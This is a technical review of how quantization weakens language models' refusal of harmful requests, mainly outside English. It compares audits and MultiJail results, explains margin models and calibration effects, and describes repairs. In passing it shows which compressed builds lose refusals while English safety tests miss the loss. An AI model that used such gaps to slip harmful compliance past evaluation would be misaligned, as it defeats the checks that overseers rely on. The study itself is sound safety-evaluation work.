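Kadadekar and Kaya both tested 4-bit copies of Llama-3.2-3B and got conflicting results. In Kadadekar's audit, the model's refusal rate fell by 22.7 points with AWQ and 20.9 with GPTQ. In Kaya's, its compliance rate fell by 10.3 points with plain rounding and 5.2 with GPTQ, and was about the same as the original's with AWQ.

AdvBench requests state the harm openly, while Kaya's jailbreak prompts disguise it. Llama's shift in Kaya's experiment seems to depend on the disguise and on the model choosing its own opening words, but these cannot fully explain it. Kaya also sent Llama openly harmful requests, and compliance with those also fell, from 6.4% to 4.4%.

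The builds also differed. Kaya made AWQ and GPTQ builds with mlx-lm, which runs on Apple computers, while Kadadekar used AutoAWQ and AutoGPTQ. Programs that use the same method can produce different rounded weights, since their calibration text and settings can differ. If the direction of a shift in refusal depends on the pattern of rounding errors, two AWQ builds of one model can behave differently. The labels could add to the gap, because Kadadekar's audit counts an evasive or garbled reply as lost refusal, while Kaya's judge counted only replies that did what the user asked.

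Nobody has run Kadadekar's builds on Kaya's prompts, or the reverse, so the effect of each difference is unknown. Both audits found only small changes with Q4_K_M. It changed refusal by at most 2.7 points in Kadadekar's six models, and in Kaya's experiment it raised Llama's compliance by 2.5 points, an increase that could be due to chance.

### Refusals close to the boundary

Both audits show that refusal changes unevenly, and research on decision margins suggests which refusals fail first. A margin measures how much higher a model scores one choice than another. For refusal, it can be the score of the token that starts a refusal minus the score of the token that starts a compliant reply. A positive margin means the model refuses, and a small positive margin means it almost complied.

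Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026) studied margins in 16 language models. According to *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a paper on small models that make single decisions, they propose that rounding changes a margin m to roughly

m′ ≈ c·m + b

where c is usually below one. Margins therefore shrink, and the fitted line predicts how many decisions change. Shrinking alone cannot reverse a decision, because a positive number multiplied by a positive c stays positive. A reversal requires either a shift b in the other direction or some random error η on top. If η follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the chance that a refusal with margin m turns into compliance is

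P(flip) = Φ( −(c·m + b) / σ )

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With c = 1, b = 0 and σ = 1, a refusal with a margin of 3 breaks 0.1% of the time, and one with a margin of 0.5 breaks 31% of the time.

Quantization can both shrink and shift decision margins, and the balance varies by model. For the small model in *Sirius-Tiamat*, the scale c stayed between 0.95 and 1.01 while the shift b fell from −0.02 at 8 bits to −1.23 at 3 bits, so rounding mostly shifted the margins down and made them noisier. By contrast, *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) reports that shrinking explained most of the change after plain 4-bit rounding in seven reward models, which score the quality of replies. In both papers, decisions with small margins are the easiest to reverse. In *Sirius-Tiamat*, the original margin alone predicted which decisions changed with an AUC between 0.72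 and 0.99.

There is less evidence on refusal itself. Kaya describes a workshop paper by Razan and Shivam (2026) that compared 4-bit quantization errors with random noise by measuring margins at the first token of the reply. Random noise predicted fewer changes than occurred, and the refusals that broke were the weakest in the original model. This is the most direct support for the idea that weak refusals break first.

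*Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* reports the same relationship for biased answers. After quantization, up to 21% of individual answers changed between biased and unbiased while the overall scores stayed the same, and uncertain answers were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones. *QuantiBias* (2026) uses margins to explain why bias in open-ended answers got worse at lower precision while refusal of openly harmful requests persisted. Developers train models directly to refuse such requests, which should leave wide margins. That explanation fits the small changes in Kadadekar's GGUF builds at 4 bits and above, but not the large AWQ and GPTQ losses.

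### What margins predict for other languages

If quantization breaks low-margin refusals first, it should remove more refusals in languages where models refuse less reliably. This is an inference from English results, since none of these studies measured refusal margins in another language. However, the refusal signal is weaker in many lower-resource languages, and refusals in those languages vary more across repeated requests.

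The inference also requires an assumption about the direction of the change, because rounding can turn compliance into refusal as well as refusal into compliance. The table assumes that the margins for all harmful requests in a language follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and that the model refuses whenever the margin is above zero. It shows the refusal rate after adding random noise with standard deviation 0.5, and after a uniform shift of 0.3 toward compliance. The numbers are illustrative, not measured.

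| Refusal before | After noise | After shift |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 87.4% | 83.7% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 38.2% |
| 10% | 12.6% | 5.7% |

Random errors alone move every refusal rate toward 50%, so a language in which the model rarely refuses would gain refusals. This may be why they had little average effect on Llama, which complied with 45% of Kaya's jailbreak prompts before quantization, already close to 50%. A shift toward compliance lowers refusal in every language, and the drop in percentage points is largest where the model refused about half the time. The share of refusals lost is larger where the model refused less often, rising from about 7% in the top row to 43% in the bottom row.

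On this reasoning, refusal could fall by more percentage points for Gemma-2-9B in Burmese, where it refused 55% of harmful requests at full precision, than for Qwen2.5-7B in Amharic, where it refused 4%. Refusal in English, at around 90% in both models, should fall less than in Burmese. If a quantized build instead shifts margins toward refusal, as Kaya's 4-bit Llama did in English, refusal might rise more in the weaker languages than in English.

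The link between weak refusal signals and narrow refusal margins is also uncertain. Aziz and colleagues measured the harm signal after the model had read the request, while a refusal margin compares the possible first tokens of the reply. Kaya's builds showed that the signal can move without any change in behavior. A test of the prediction, such as the one Al Hakim and colleagues ran in English, Korean and Arabic, also has to count invalid replies separately from harmful ones.

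## The direct test in English, Korean and Arabic

The studies so far measured refusal either in many languages at full precision or in English at low precision. Al Hakim and colleagues, whose paper appeared in the Findings of ACL in July 2026, varied both language and precision. They sent MultiJail's harmful requests in English, Korean and Arabic to three chat models before and after quantization, and concluded that quantization generally weakens safety, most of all outside English. At 4 bits the models gave fewer safe replies in Korean and Arabic, but mostly because they produced nonsense instead. Harmful compliance clearly rose in only a few cases.

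This appears to be the only published study that reports replies to harmful requests by both language and precision. The closest other study is *QuantiBias*, in which Qwen3.6-27B refused about 98% of openly harmful requests at every quantized precision, down to 1.1 bits per weight. However, its main results give one refusal rate per build, and its eight-language section is a separate test of stereotypes. An undergraduate in Mumbai has proposed a more direct comparison in *quantization and the multilingual safety gap*, a funding request on Manifund, where donors back research projects. The project would run MultiJail in all ten languages on 16-bit and 4-bit copies of Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. As of August 2026 the main experiments had not begun, for lack of computing time.

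### The setup

Al Hakim and colleagues quantized Gemma-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, each with two 4-bit methods, GPTQ and AWQ, and three 8-bit methods, SmoothQuant, FP8 and LLM.int8(). They kept the settings from each method's original paper, including the calibration text, which is mostly English web text for GPTQ and AWQ.

Each build answered all 315 requests three times in each language, with a different random seed each time, for a total of 945 replies per build in each language. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, saw each request with its reply but was told to ignore the harm in the request and label only the reply.

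### Where the lost safe replies went

Each cell below gives the safe, unsafe and invalid shares, in that order. The shares don't quite add up to 100, presumably because the judge returned no usable label for a few replies.

| Model and language | Full precision | GPTQ | AWQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, English | 92.9 / 6.9 / 0.2 | 93.4 / 6.1 / 0.2 | 93.7 / 6.2 / 0.1 |
| Gemma, Korean | 50.9 / 40.8 / 7.6 | 43.9 / 46.6 / 9.1 | 45.3 / 45.0 / 9.5 |
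| Gemma, Arabic | 57.1 / 30.3 / 12.4 | 55.8 / 28.9 / 14.9 | 56.0 / 31.4 / 11.7 |
| Llama, English | 83.3 / 16.0 / 0.3 | 78.7 / 19.2 / 1.6 | 80.6 / 17.5 / 1.6 |
| Llama, Korean | 15.2 / 26.3 / 58.1 | 6.9 / 20.5 / 72.2 | 9.6 / 22.4 / 67.6 |
| Llama, Arabic | 31.9 / 21.4 / 46.0 | 15.3 / 15.2 / 68.8 | 24.7 / 11.1 / 63.8 |
| Qwen, English | 87.1 / 12.5 / 0.3 | 87.0 / 12.7 / 0.2 | 87.7 / 12.1 / 0.0 |
| Qwen, Korean | 81.3 / 10.5 / 7.9 | 74.5 / 13.7 / 11.5 | 80.2 / 11.4 / 8.1 |
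| Qwen, Arabic | 81.4 / 11.3 / 7.2 | 72.3 / 14.4 / 13.2 | 77.6 / 12.7 / 9.6 |

The safe share fell in all 12 Korean and Arabic 4-bit cells, by 1.1 to 16.5 points. In English it fell by more than a point only in Llama, and it rose slightly in three of the six builds. GPTQ lowered the safe share more than AWQ in every Korean and Arabic comparison. The average drop with GPTQ was 7.4 points in Korean and 9.0 in Arabic, compared with 4.1 in each language with AWQ. This fits the claim by Lin and colleagues that AWQ overfits its calibration text less than GPTQ does, but nobody has tested this explanation by rerunning the builds with Korean or Arabic calibration text.

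The next table shows the average changes, in percentage points, over the six 4-bit builds and the eight working 8-bit builds. It leaves out Gemma with SmoothQuant, which produced only nonsense.

| Bits | Language | Safe | Unsafe | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | English | −0.9 | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| 4 | Korean | −5.7 | +0.7 | +5.1 |
| 4 | Arabic | −6.5 | −2.0 | +8.5 |
| 8 | English | −0.1 | −0.3 | +0.1 |
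| 8 | Korean | −1.1 | +0.1 | +1.1 |
| 8 | Arabic | −1.5 | +0.2 | +1.1 |

At 4 bits, the average excess loss was 4.8 points in Korean and 5.6 in Arabic. Nearly all of it came from an increase in invalid replies. The share of unsafe replies rose about as much in Korean as in English, and it fell in Arabic.

These averages combine models that behaved differently. In Korean and Arabic, the unsafe share rose in 7 of the 8 cells for Gemma and Qwen and fell in all 4 for Llama. Averaged over Gemma and Qwen, it rose by 3.5 points in Korean and 1.1 in Arabic, and fell by 0.4 in English.

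### Llama stopped making sense

Llama with GPTQ had the largest losses in the study. In Arabic, its share of safe responses fell by 16.5 points and its share of unsafe responses by 6.1, while its share of invalid responses rose by 22.8. After quantization, the model was less likely to refuse a harmful request in Arabic, but also less likely to give harmful help.

If rounding errors mostly derail long replies, harmful answers should disappear faster than short refusals. This happened only in Arabic with AWQ, where Llama lost 48% of its unsafe replies and 23% of its safe ones. In the other three cases, safe replies disappeared faster. In Korean with GPTQ, for example, Llama lost 55% of its safe replies and 22% of its unsafe ones.

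After quantization, a larger share of the replies that still made sense was harmful. In Korean with GPTQ, unsafe replies rose from 63% to 75% of those classed as safe or unsafe. By this measure, harm rose in 10 of the 12 Korean and Arabic cells, including three of Llama's four. The exceptions were Llama with AWQ and Gemma with GPTQ, both in Arabic. This ratio matters if people retry after a garbled reply, because they eventually get one that makes sense. It doesn't cleanly measure willingness to help, since quantization may garble some kinds of reply more than others.

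Llama's full-precision results are also hard to reconcile with other measurements. Aziz and colleagues found that the same model, also at full precision, refused 50.5% of harmful requests in Korean and 79.7% in Arabic. Here its safe shares were only 15.2% and 31.9%, although the safe share should normally be a little higher than the refusal rate. The two studies used different requests, but that doesn't seem to explain the gap, because their results for Qwen nearly agree (77.3% against 81.3% in Korean, and 82.5% against 81.4% in Arabic). Different labels can't explain it either, because if Llama refused four out of five Arabic requests, at most one reply in five could have been incoherent, and the judge here called 46% of its Arabic replies invalid.

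The way Al Hakim and colleagues ran Llama may therefore have made it less coherent outside English before they quantized anything. Meta does not list Korean or Arabic among the languages that Llama 3.1 supports, so the model may be unusually sensitive to how it is run in them. The drops after quantization could still be real, but half of the model's replies were incoherent to begin with, so they are weak evidence of how a working model would lose its refusals.

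### Gemma and Qwen complied more

The 8-bit builds give a rough idea of how much the unsafe share moves when little has changed in the model. Across the eight working 8-bit builds, the unsafe share in Korean or Arabic never rose by more than 1.6 points. Four of the seven rises at 4 bits were clearly larger:

- Gemma in Korean, up 5.7 points with GPTQ and 4.1 with AWQ;
- Qwen with GPTQ, up 3.2 points in Korean and 3.1 in Arabic.

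The other three rises were between 1.0 and 1.4 points.

Gemma in Korean is the clearest case of quantization making a model give harmful help more often. Across 945 replies, the GPTQ version gave 66 fewer safe replies than the full-precision model, 54 more unsafe ones and 14 more invalid ones, so most of the drop in safe replies was due to harmful compliance. The full-precision model already gave harmful help on two out of five Korean requests. In English, the GPTQ version gave slightly more safe replies than the full-precision model.

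This agrees with the argument that refusals held by a narrow margin should break first. Gemma's refusal rate in Korean was near 50%, where many margins should be narrow. But its rate in Arabic was almost as low, at 57%. The unsafe share there moved by only 1.4 points in either direction, so weak refusal at full precision was not enough to predict where the losses would fall.

### Qwen with GPTQ, worked through

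Qwen with GPTQ shows most plainly what an English test fails to see. The shares convert back into whole replies out of 945:

| Language | Safe | Unsafe | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 823 → 822 | 118 → 120 | 3 → 2 |
| Korean | 768 → 704 | 99 → 129 | 75 → 109 |
| Arabic | 769 → 683 | 107 → 136 | 68 → 125 |

After GPTQ quantization, Qwen lost one of its 823 safe replies in English, 64 in Korean and 86 in Arabic. In Korean, about half of the lost replies became harmful and half became invalid. Arabic had 29 more harmful replies and 57 more invalid ones. The share of safe replies fell 6.7 points more in Korean than in English, and 9.0 points more in Arabic. At full precision, both languages were less than 6 points behind English, but after GPTQ the gap was 12.5 points in Korean and 14.7 in Arabic.

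Different starting levels don't explain why harmful compliance rose more in Korean and Arabic than in English. If the margins in each language follow a bell curve and quantization shifts them all by the same amount, the shift that raises Korean harmful compliance from 10.5% to 13.7% would raise English from 12.5% to about 16%. The measured English figure was 12.7%. Either rounding moved the margins further in Korean and Arabic than in English, or Qwen got worse at those two languages and missed the harm in some requests. Calibrating on English text could cause either. Invalid replies rose at the same time, which suggests that weaker language ability was at least part of the problem.

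The other English tests would not have flagged the build either. Qwen's attack success rate on Do-Not-Answer went from 3.2% to 3.4%. Its win rate rose from 70.7% to 71.3% on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness in which a judge compares replies with those of an older OpenAI model.

The HEx-PHI results might have raised some suspicion about Qwen's GPTQ build, but they gave no reason to reject it in favor of the SmoothQuant build. Al Hakim and colleagues made this test deliberately harsh. For each of 300 requests, they generated replies under 49 decoding settings and kept the one that a scoring model rated most harmful. Qwen's attack success rate rose from 12.7% to 15.0% in the GPTQ build, which is seven more requests. It rose slightly more, to 15.3%, in the SmoothQuant build, which lost only 0.5 points of its safe share in Korean and 1.6 in Arabic.

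If a developer shipped any build whose safe share on English MultiJail fell by no more than 2 points, all four 4-bit builds of Gemma and Qwen would pass, although each lost at least 3.8 points in Korean or Arabic. Both Llama builds would fail, with falls of 2.6 and 4.6 points. Yet harmful compliance in Korean and Arabic fell for Llama and rose most for Gemma, so the English test ranked the builds in almost the reverse order on that measure.

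### Four bits or fixed steps

Al Hakim and colleagues also conclude that dynamic quantization preserves safety better than static quantization. The evidence for this is weak, because both dynamic methods they tested use 8 bits, while two of the three static methods use 4. They acknowledge that the third static method, SmoothQuant, which uses 8 bits, was almost as stable as the dynamic ones in Llama and Qwen.

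| Build | Korean safe share | Arabic safe share |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, FP8 (dynamic, 8 bits) | −0.6 | −1.5 |
| Llama, LLM.int8() (dynamic, 8 bits) | −1.9 | −3.6 |
| Llama, SmoothQuant (static, 8 bits) | −2.2 | −5.4 |
| Llama, AWQ (static, 4 bits) | −5.6 | −7.2 |
| Llama, GPTQ (static, 4 bits) | −8.4 | −16.5 |
| Qwen, FP8 (dynamic, 8 bits) | −0.3 | −2.2 |
| Qwen, LLM.int8() (dynamic, 8 bits) | +0.5 | +0.4 |
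| Qwen, SmoothQuant (static, 8 bits) | −0.5 | −1.6 |
| Qwen, AWQ (static, 4 bits) | −1.1 | −3.8 |
| Qwen, GPTQ (static, 4 bits) | −6.8 | −9.1 |

SmoothQuant was a little worse than the dynamic methods on Llama and about the same on Qwen. Going from 8 bits to 4 had a larger effect. Testing the claim about dynamic methods would require either a dynamic method at 4 bits or static and dynamic versions of the same 8-bit format.

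The 8-bit changes are small enough that software details could have caused some of them. Abbas and colleagues found that the output of LLM.int8() for a request depends on which other requests share its batch. In each of six small models, rearranging the batches changed between 57% and 119% as many answers as quantization did. Even padding the inputs changed some answers. They traced the effect to rounding activations to 8 bits, and it did not occur with NF4, which doesn't round activations. The falls of one or two points in Korean and Arabic at 8 bits are therefore weak evidence, although they are in the same direction as the larger falls at 4 bits.

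### Variation between runs

Three runs per build allow a check on chance. If s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the safe share before and after quantization, the standard error of the difference between two three-run averages is

SE = √( (s₁² + s₂²) / 3 )

For Qwen with GPTQ in Arabic, the standard deviations were 1.0 and 2.6, which gives a standard error of 1.6 points. The fall of 9.1 points is nearly six times that. In English, the standard deviations were 3.0 and 0.6, which gives a standard error of 1.8 points, and the change was almost zero. The fall was more than twice its standard error in 8 of the 12 Korean and Arabic cells. The exceptions were the two Gemma builds in Arabic and the AWQ builds of Llama and Qwen in Korean.

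The drop in all 12 cells is weaker evidence than it looks. The two 4-bit builds of a model share one full-precision baseline per language, so a baseline that was high by chance would make both builds appear to decline. The three runs also used the same 315 requests, so they measure the randomness of the replies but not the uncertainty from the choice of requests.

The standard deviations contain an error. In all 54 rows of the three result tables, the safe and unsafe shares have the same standard deviation to three decimal places. This could happen in a row where the invalid share hardly varies, because nearly every reply that stops being safe then becomes unsafe, but it cannot happen in every row. The three shares and the few unlabeled replies add up to 100%, so the standard deviation of the invalid share can't exceed the sum of the others' standard deviations.

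Llama in Arabic at full precision breaks this rule. The tables give standard deviations of 1.3 for the safe share, 1.3 for the unsafe share and 5.9 for the invalid share. The seven unlabeled replies could add at most another 1.3, so the invalid share's standard deviation could not have exceeded 3.9. Four of Llama's five quantized builds in Arabic break the rule too. Most likely, someone copied the safe column into the unsafe one or the reverse. The safe share is the study's headline measure, so the unsafe column is probably the wrong one, but the tables can't confirm that. If it is, the error bars above are still valid, but the unsafe shares have none. The rise of about 3 points in Qwen's harmful compliance can then be compared only with the changes at 8 bits.

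Llama's runs in Korean also varied more than different random seeds would explain. The invalid share at full precision averaged 58%, with a standard deviation of 13.2 points between runs. If only the sampled tokens had changed, the standard deviation across three runs of 315 requests should have been about 3 points. Some other setting probably changed between runs, and it may be connected to Llama's unusually low safe shares. Gemma and Qwen varied much less, which is another reason to give their results more weight.

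### One judge for three languages

A single model assigned all the MultiJail labels, and the paper reports no check of that model against human labels in Korean or Arabic. Deng and colleagues translated replies into English before labeling them, but Al Hakim and colleagues don't mention doing so.

A judge that makes the same mistakes at every precision can hide an effect but can't invent one. Abbas and colleagues show this with a simple model of measurement. Let p be the true share of unsafe replies, s the share of unsafe replies that the judge catches, and c the share of other replies that it correctly leaves alone. The measured share is then

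m = s·p + (1 − c)(1 − p)

If s and c stay fixed and the judge is better than chance, quantization can only move m in the same direction as p. If s changes with precision, m and p can move in opposite directions. Suppose the true unsafe share in Korean rises from 40% to 46% after quantization, and the judge never mislabels a harmless reply. It catches 80% of the harmful replies at full precision but only 60% after quantization, because the text is clumsier and the judge labels more of it invalid. The measured unsafe share then falls from 32.0% to 27.6%, even though the true share rose.

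This could have happened with Llama. A garbled reply can still contain usable instructions, and a judge that has to choose one label may or may not count it as compliance. The opposite error could have happened with Gemma if the judge counted clumsy but harmless Korean as compliance.

Nobody has measured such errors in these languages, so how much they matter is uncertain. Even in English, Abbas and colleagues found large differences between judges. WildGuard, a safety classifier with 7 billion weights, caught 81.5% of the replies that people had labeled harmful or partly harmful, while the smaller Llama Guard 3 caught 55.6%. In *QuantiBias*, changing the judge altered the conclusion about quantization. With a small judge from the same family as the tested model, the rate of stereotypes in open-ended answers rose from 4.2% at 4 bits to 7.8% at about 1 bit. With an independent judge, the rate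 was much higher but rose only slightly, from 23.8% to 26.6%.

### Two damaged builds

Llama with GPTQ also had a strange result on SafetyBench, a set of 11,434 multiple-choice safety questions that the study used only in English. Its accuracy fell from 76.5% to 34.7%, and Gemma with SmoothQuant scored 35.8%. The prompt lists three options, so both scores are close to the one-third expected from guessing.

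Unlike that build, Llama with GPTQ still worked in English. Its win rate on AlpacaEval was 65.8%, one point below the original, and 78.7% of its English replies on MultiJail were safe. SafetyBench doesn't ask the model to write anything. It takes the answer letter with the highest probability, so a build that has picked up a strong preference for one letter can fall to chance while still writing well. Abbas and colleagues found that such scoring can be badly misleading. On the same questions about factual errors, 4-bit quantization seemed to raise SmolLM2-1.7B's accuracy by 9.8 points under one scoring rule and lower it by 13.6 under another.

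A fault in the build or the scoring is therefore more plausible than a loss of Llama's knowledge about safety, though the paper doesn't offer an explanation. The results on Jigsaw, a toxicity-detection test that also relies on probabilities, don't settle whether this build is faulty. In the paper's main results, GPTQ barely changed Llama's score, from 0.739 to 0.737. In the appendix, the same measure for the same builds fell from 0.567 to 0.446, which is below chance.

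The result affects the paper's overall ranking of methods. Al Hakim and colleagues average the changes on six safety measures, three of which are the MultiJail languages, into one score per build. For Llama with GPTQ, the average is a loss of 12.2 points, and SafetyBench accounts for 7.0 of them. Averaged over the other five measures, the loss would be 6.3 points. GPTQ would still be the worst method for Llama, but by a much smaller margin.

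The paper's averages rightly exclude Gemma with SmoothQuant, because its failure had little to do with language. An ordinary quality check would also have caught the failure, since the model's win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 60.2% to 0.2%.

### The languages and bit widths left out

MultiJail classifies Korean and Arabic as medium-resource languages. Both also use non-Latin scripts, so the study can't separate the effect of script from that of training text. It leaves out the languages in which refusal was weakest at full precision, such as Swahili, Amharic and Javanese. It also leaves out Bengali, which lost the most in many of the low-bit translation tests. MultiJail already has requests in all of these except Amharic, and *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) uses HEx-PHI translated with Google Translate into MultiJail's nine non-English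 languages.

Models probably also give more invalid replies in languages they handle less well, so a lower share of safe replies would be even harder to interpret there than it is for Llama in Korean.

Al Hakim and colleagues didn't test any models below 4 bits, where most of the large losses in translation appeared. All their models have 7 or 8 billion weights, and they note that larger ones may behave differently. They also didn't test the GGUF files that people commonly run on laptops. In the English audits, GGUF Q4_K_M builds changed refusal much less than AWQ and GPTQ builds did, but whether that holds in Korean is unknown.

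The largest gap in the study's design is that it has no capability control in Korean or Arabic. The closest substitute is MBBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes with one correct answer each, which the study ran in English, Spanish, Dutch and Turkish. Averaged over the six 4-bit builds, accuracy fell by 2.2 points in English, 3.5 in Spanish, 2.8 in Dutch and 2.1 in Turkish, so the other languages lost at most slightly more than English. Korean and Arabic may well differ. In Soualhi's exam tests, four newer small models lost between 0.7 and 11.4 points in Arabic at 4 bits.

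An Arabic reading test, used as a control, would help explain the loss of 86 safe replies in Arabic when Qwen was quantized with GPTQ. A similar drop in the reading score would suggest a general loss of Arabic ability, while a steady score would suggest weaker refusal. The planned experiment described on Manifund includes such a control, Belebele, in each of its ten languages. Al Hakim and colleagues then tested a repair that keeps the weights most important for safety and fairness at 16 bits, but without a control in Korean and Arabic, it is unclear which of the two problems the repair fixes.

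## Three repairs: calibration text, per-language corrections and protected weights

Three papers from 2026 propose ways to reduce the damage that quantization does in languages other than English. One changes the calibration text, one adds a small correction for each language to a finished build, and one protects some of the weights by keeping them at 16 bits. A repair that works is also evidence of what caused the damage. Only Al Hakim and colleagues, who tested protected weights, measured replies to harmful requests. The other two groups measured quality, mainly through perplexity.

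### How GPTQ uses its calibration text

For a layer with weights W, GPTQ looks for rounded weights Ŵ that minimize

‖WX − ŴX‖²

where each column of X holds the activations that entered the layer at one token of the calibration text. If E is the rounding error, Ŵ − W, then the quantity to minimize is ‖EX‖². An error therefore matters only if the calibration activations multiply it into the output. Where the calibration text never activates a certain combination of inputs, GPTQ can leave large errors at almost no cost.

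The method works through the layer one column of weights at a time:

1. Compute H = 2XXᵀ + λI. Each entry of XXᵀ adds up the product of two inputs over all the calibration tokens, so it is large when the two are active together. The small constant λ keeps the matrix invertible.
2. Round column j to the nearest allowed values. Each weight w in it becomes q and leaves an error d = w − q.
3. Change each remaining weight in the same row, in column k, by −d·[H⁻¹]ⱼₖ / [H⁻¹]ⱼⱼ. This cancels part of the error on the calibration text.
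4. Repeat with the next column, using the changed weights.

Suppose a row has two weights, 0.33 and 0.24, the rounding step is 0.1, and the two inputs are always equal in English text. GPTQ rounds 0.33 to 0.3 and adds the lost 0.03 to the other weight. That weight becomes 0.27, which rounds to 0.3. In another language, the second input might always have the opposite sign to the first.

| Text | Inputs | Original output | Plain rounding (0.3, 0.2) | GPTQ on English text (0.3, 0.3) |
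|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1, 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Other language | 1, −1 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

GPTQ cuts the English error from 0.07 to 0.03 and raises the other language's error from 0.01 to 0.09. With equal amounts of both languages in the calibration text, the off-diagonal entries of XXᵀ would be zero, and GPTQ would leave the second weight at 0.2. The effect is less extreme in real layers, which have thousands of inputs and partial correlations. But calibrating on English can still give another language a larger error than no calibration would.

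AWQ is less prone to this error because it uses only the average size of the activations in each channel, not how the channels vary together.

### Calibrating in other languages

Chimoto, Elhoushi and Bassett (2026), in *Calibrating Beyond English*, varied the calibration text while holding the number of tokens constant. They quantized Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 4 bits with GPTQ and AWQ, using eight calibration settings. Five used a single language (English, French, Swahili, Chinese or Xhosa), with the non-English text machine-translated from the English. The other three used mixtures of web text: an unbalanced multilingual sample, a sample spread over 112 languages, and a balanced sample of the ten test languages. The test measured perplexity on Wikipedia articles in English, French, Chinese and seven African languages.

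The table shows Llama's perplexity as a multiple of its perplexity at full precision, so 1.13 means a rise of 13%.

| Language | 4 bits, no calibration | GPTQ, English text | GPTQ, Swahili text | GPTQ, ten languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.14 | 1.13 | 1.27 | 1.12 |
| French | 1.11 | 1.17 | 1.39 | 1.09 |
| Chinese | 1.16 | 1.29 | 1.58 | 1.13 |
| Yoruba | 1.24 | 1.28 | 1.48 | 1.12 |
| Swahili | 1.20 | 1.34 | 1.48 | 1.11 |
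| Igbo | 1.33 | 1.66 | 2.46 | 1.27 |
| Hausa | 1.42 | 1.73 | 2.10 | 1.30 |

GPTQ calibrated on English text did better than rounding with no calibration text in English but worse in the other nine languages, as in the worked example. Calibrating on the balanced mixture beat both in every language, including English, though Hausa and Igbo still lost more than twice as much as English. Some of their extra loss also appeared with no calibration, so the calibration language is only one cause of the gap between languages.

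Averaged over the ten languages, Llama's perplexity fell from 21.6 with English calibration text to 18.1 with the balanced mixture, the largest gain Chimoto and colleagues report. This average can overstate the benefit, because about a third of the 3.5-point gain comes from Xhosa alone, where the model's perplexity was 69 even at full precision. Qwen's average fell from 18.1 to 17.0.

The choice of calibration text hardly mattered for AWQ. Llama's average perplexity was 14.9 with English text and 14.5 with Xhosa, the best single language. Chimoto and colleagues found that in one of the last layers AWQ identified the same important channel whatever the calibration language, and only the size of its signal changed. The 4-bit build had lower perplexity than the full-precision model in six of the ten languages, which raises a question about the baseline because rounding shouldn't improve a model.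 The comparisons between calibration texts are therefore more reliable than the comparisons with the original.

Matching the calibration language to the user's language did not always work. Calibrating GPTQ on Swahili text made Llama worse at Swahili than calibrating on English text did, although the Swahili text helped Qwen. Chimoto and colleagues found that the Swahili text produced a narrower range of activations than the test text, and suggest that the model then clips larger values. GPTQ doesn't round or clip activations, so this explanation doesn't fit the method well. A narrow text could still do harm by covering fewer combinations of inputs. Consistent with this, adding programming code to the Swahili text reduced Llama's Swahili perplexity from 9.6 to 7.5. Calibrating on code alone gave a lower average perplexity across ten languages (19.3) than calibrating on English web text. Variety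 in the calibration text seems to matter at least as much as its language.

The gains in perplexity carried over only weakly to tasks. These are Llama's average scores with GPTQ, with a standard error of about 1.1 points on the exam questions and about half that on the other two tests:

| Calibration text | Inference between sentences (XNLI) | Story endings (XStoryCloze) | Exam questions (Global MMLU) |
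|---|---|---|---|
| English | 45.5 | 65.0 | 48.9 |
| Swahili | 46.2 | 63.0 | 44.3 |
| 112 languages | 45.5 | 65.6 | 50.5 |
| Ten languages | 45.5 | 65.8 | 50.2 |

The multilingual texts improved results by at most 1.6 points, about the size of the error bars. Calibrating on Swahili text lowered the score on the exam questions by 4.6 points, more than any gain from the multilingual texts.

This study did not test the models with harmful requests. Its results make English calibration a plausible cause of the larger losses of safe replies under GPTQ in Korean and Arabic, since GPTQ depends on the calibration language much more than AWQ does. Changing the calibration language may still not be enough to protect refusal. Calibration texts are usually web pages and similar documents, not conversations in which a model refuses a request, so the activations that matter for refusal may be rare in them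 in any language.

### A correction for each language

Calibrating again means making and distributing a new build. *Language-Conditional Dequantization* instead repairs a build that people already use. For each language ℓ, it adds a small term to the output of every linear layer (one that multiplies its input by a matrix of weights), apart from the final output layer:

y = W_q x + (1/r)·A_ℓ B_ℓ x

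Here x is the layer's input and W_q its quantized weights. With r = 2, the matrix B_ℓ reduces the input to two numbers, and A_ℓ turns them into a correction to the output. A_ℓ starts at zero, so the correction is zero before training. Training adjusts A_ℓ and B_ℓ over 500 steps on 256 samples of text in the language, while the quantized weights stay fixed. This takes up to 20 minutes on one graphics processor and produces a file of about 7 megabytes per language.

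The experiments used Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, which GPTQ had reduced to 3 bits with English calibration text. The measure was perplexity, calculated as

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(token | earlier tokens) )

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. The share recovered is the fall in perplexity after the correction, divided by the rise that quantization had caused. In Arabic, Qwen's perplexity rose from 8.0 to 34.9, and the correction brought it down to 13.7, so the share recovered was 21.2 out of 26.9, or 79%.

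| Language | Qwen: full precision → 3 bits → corrected | Rise at 3 bits | Recovered, Qwen | Recovered, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 13.7 → 18.6 | 1.35 times | not corrected | not corrected |
| Spanish | 9.5 → 15.2 → 13.1 | 1.60 times | 36% | 52% |
| French | 10.0 → 16.4 → 14.0 | 1.64 times | 38% | 54% |
| Russian | 5.9 → 12.5 → 8.7 | 2.12 times | 57% | 72% |
| Chinese | 13.1 → 31.3 → 18.4 | 2.39 times | 71% | 76% |
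| Hindi | 4.5 → 12.3 → 5.8 | 2.73 times | 83% | 69% |
| Japanese | 11.3 → 34.2 → 18.2 | 3.04 times | 70% | 73% |
| Korean | 8.0 → 27.9 → 13.0 | 3.49 times | 75% | 77% |
| Arabic | 8.0 → 34.9 → 13.7 | 4.37 times | 79% | 80% |

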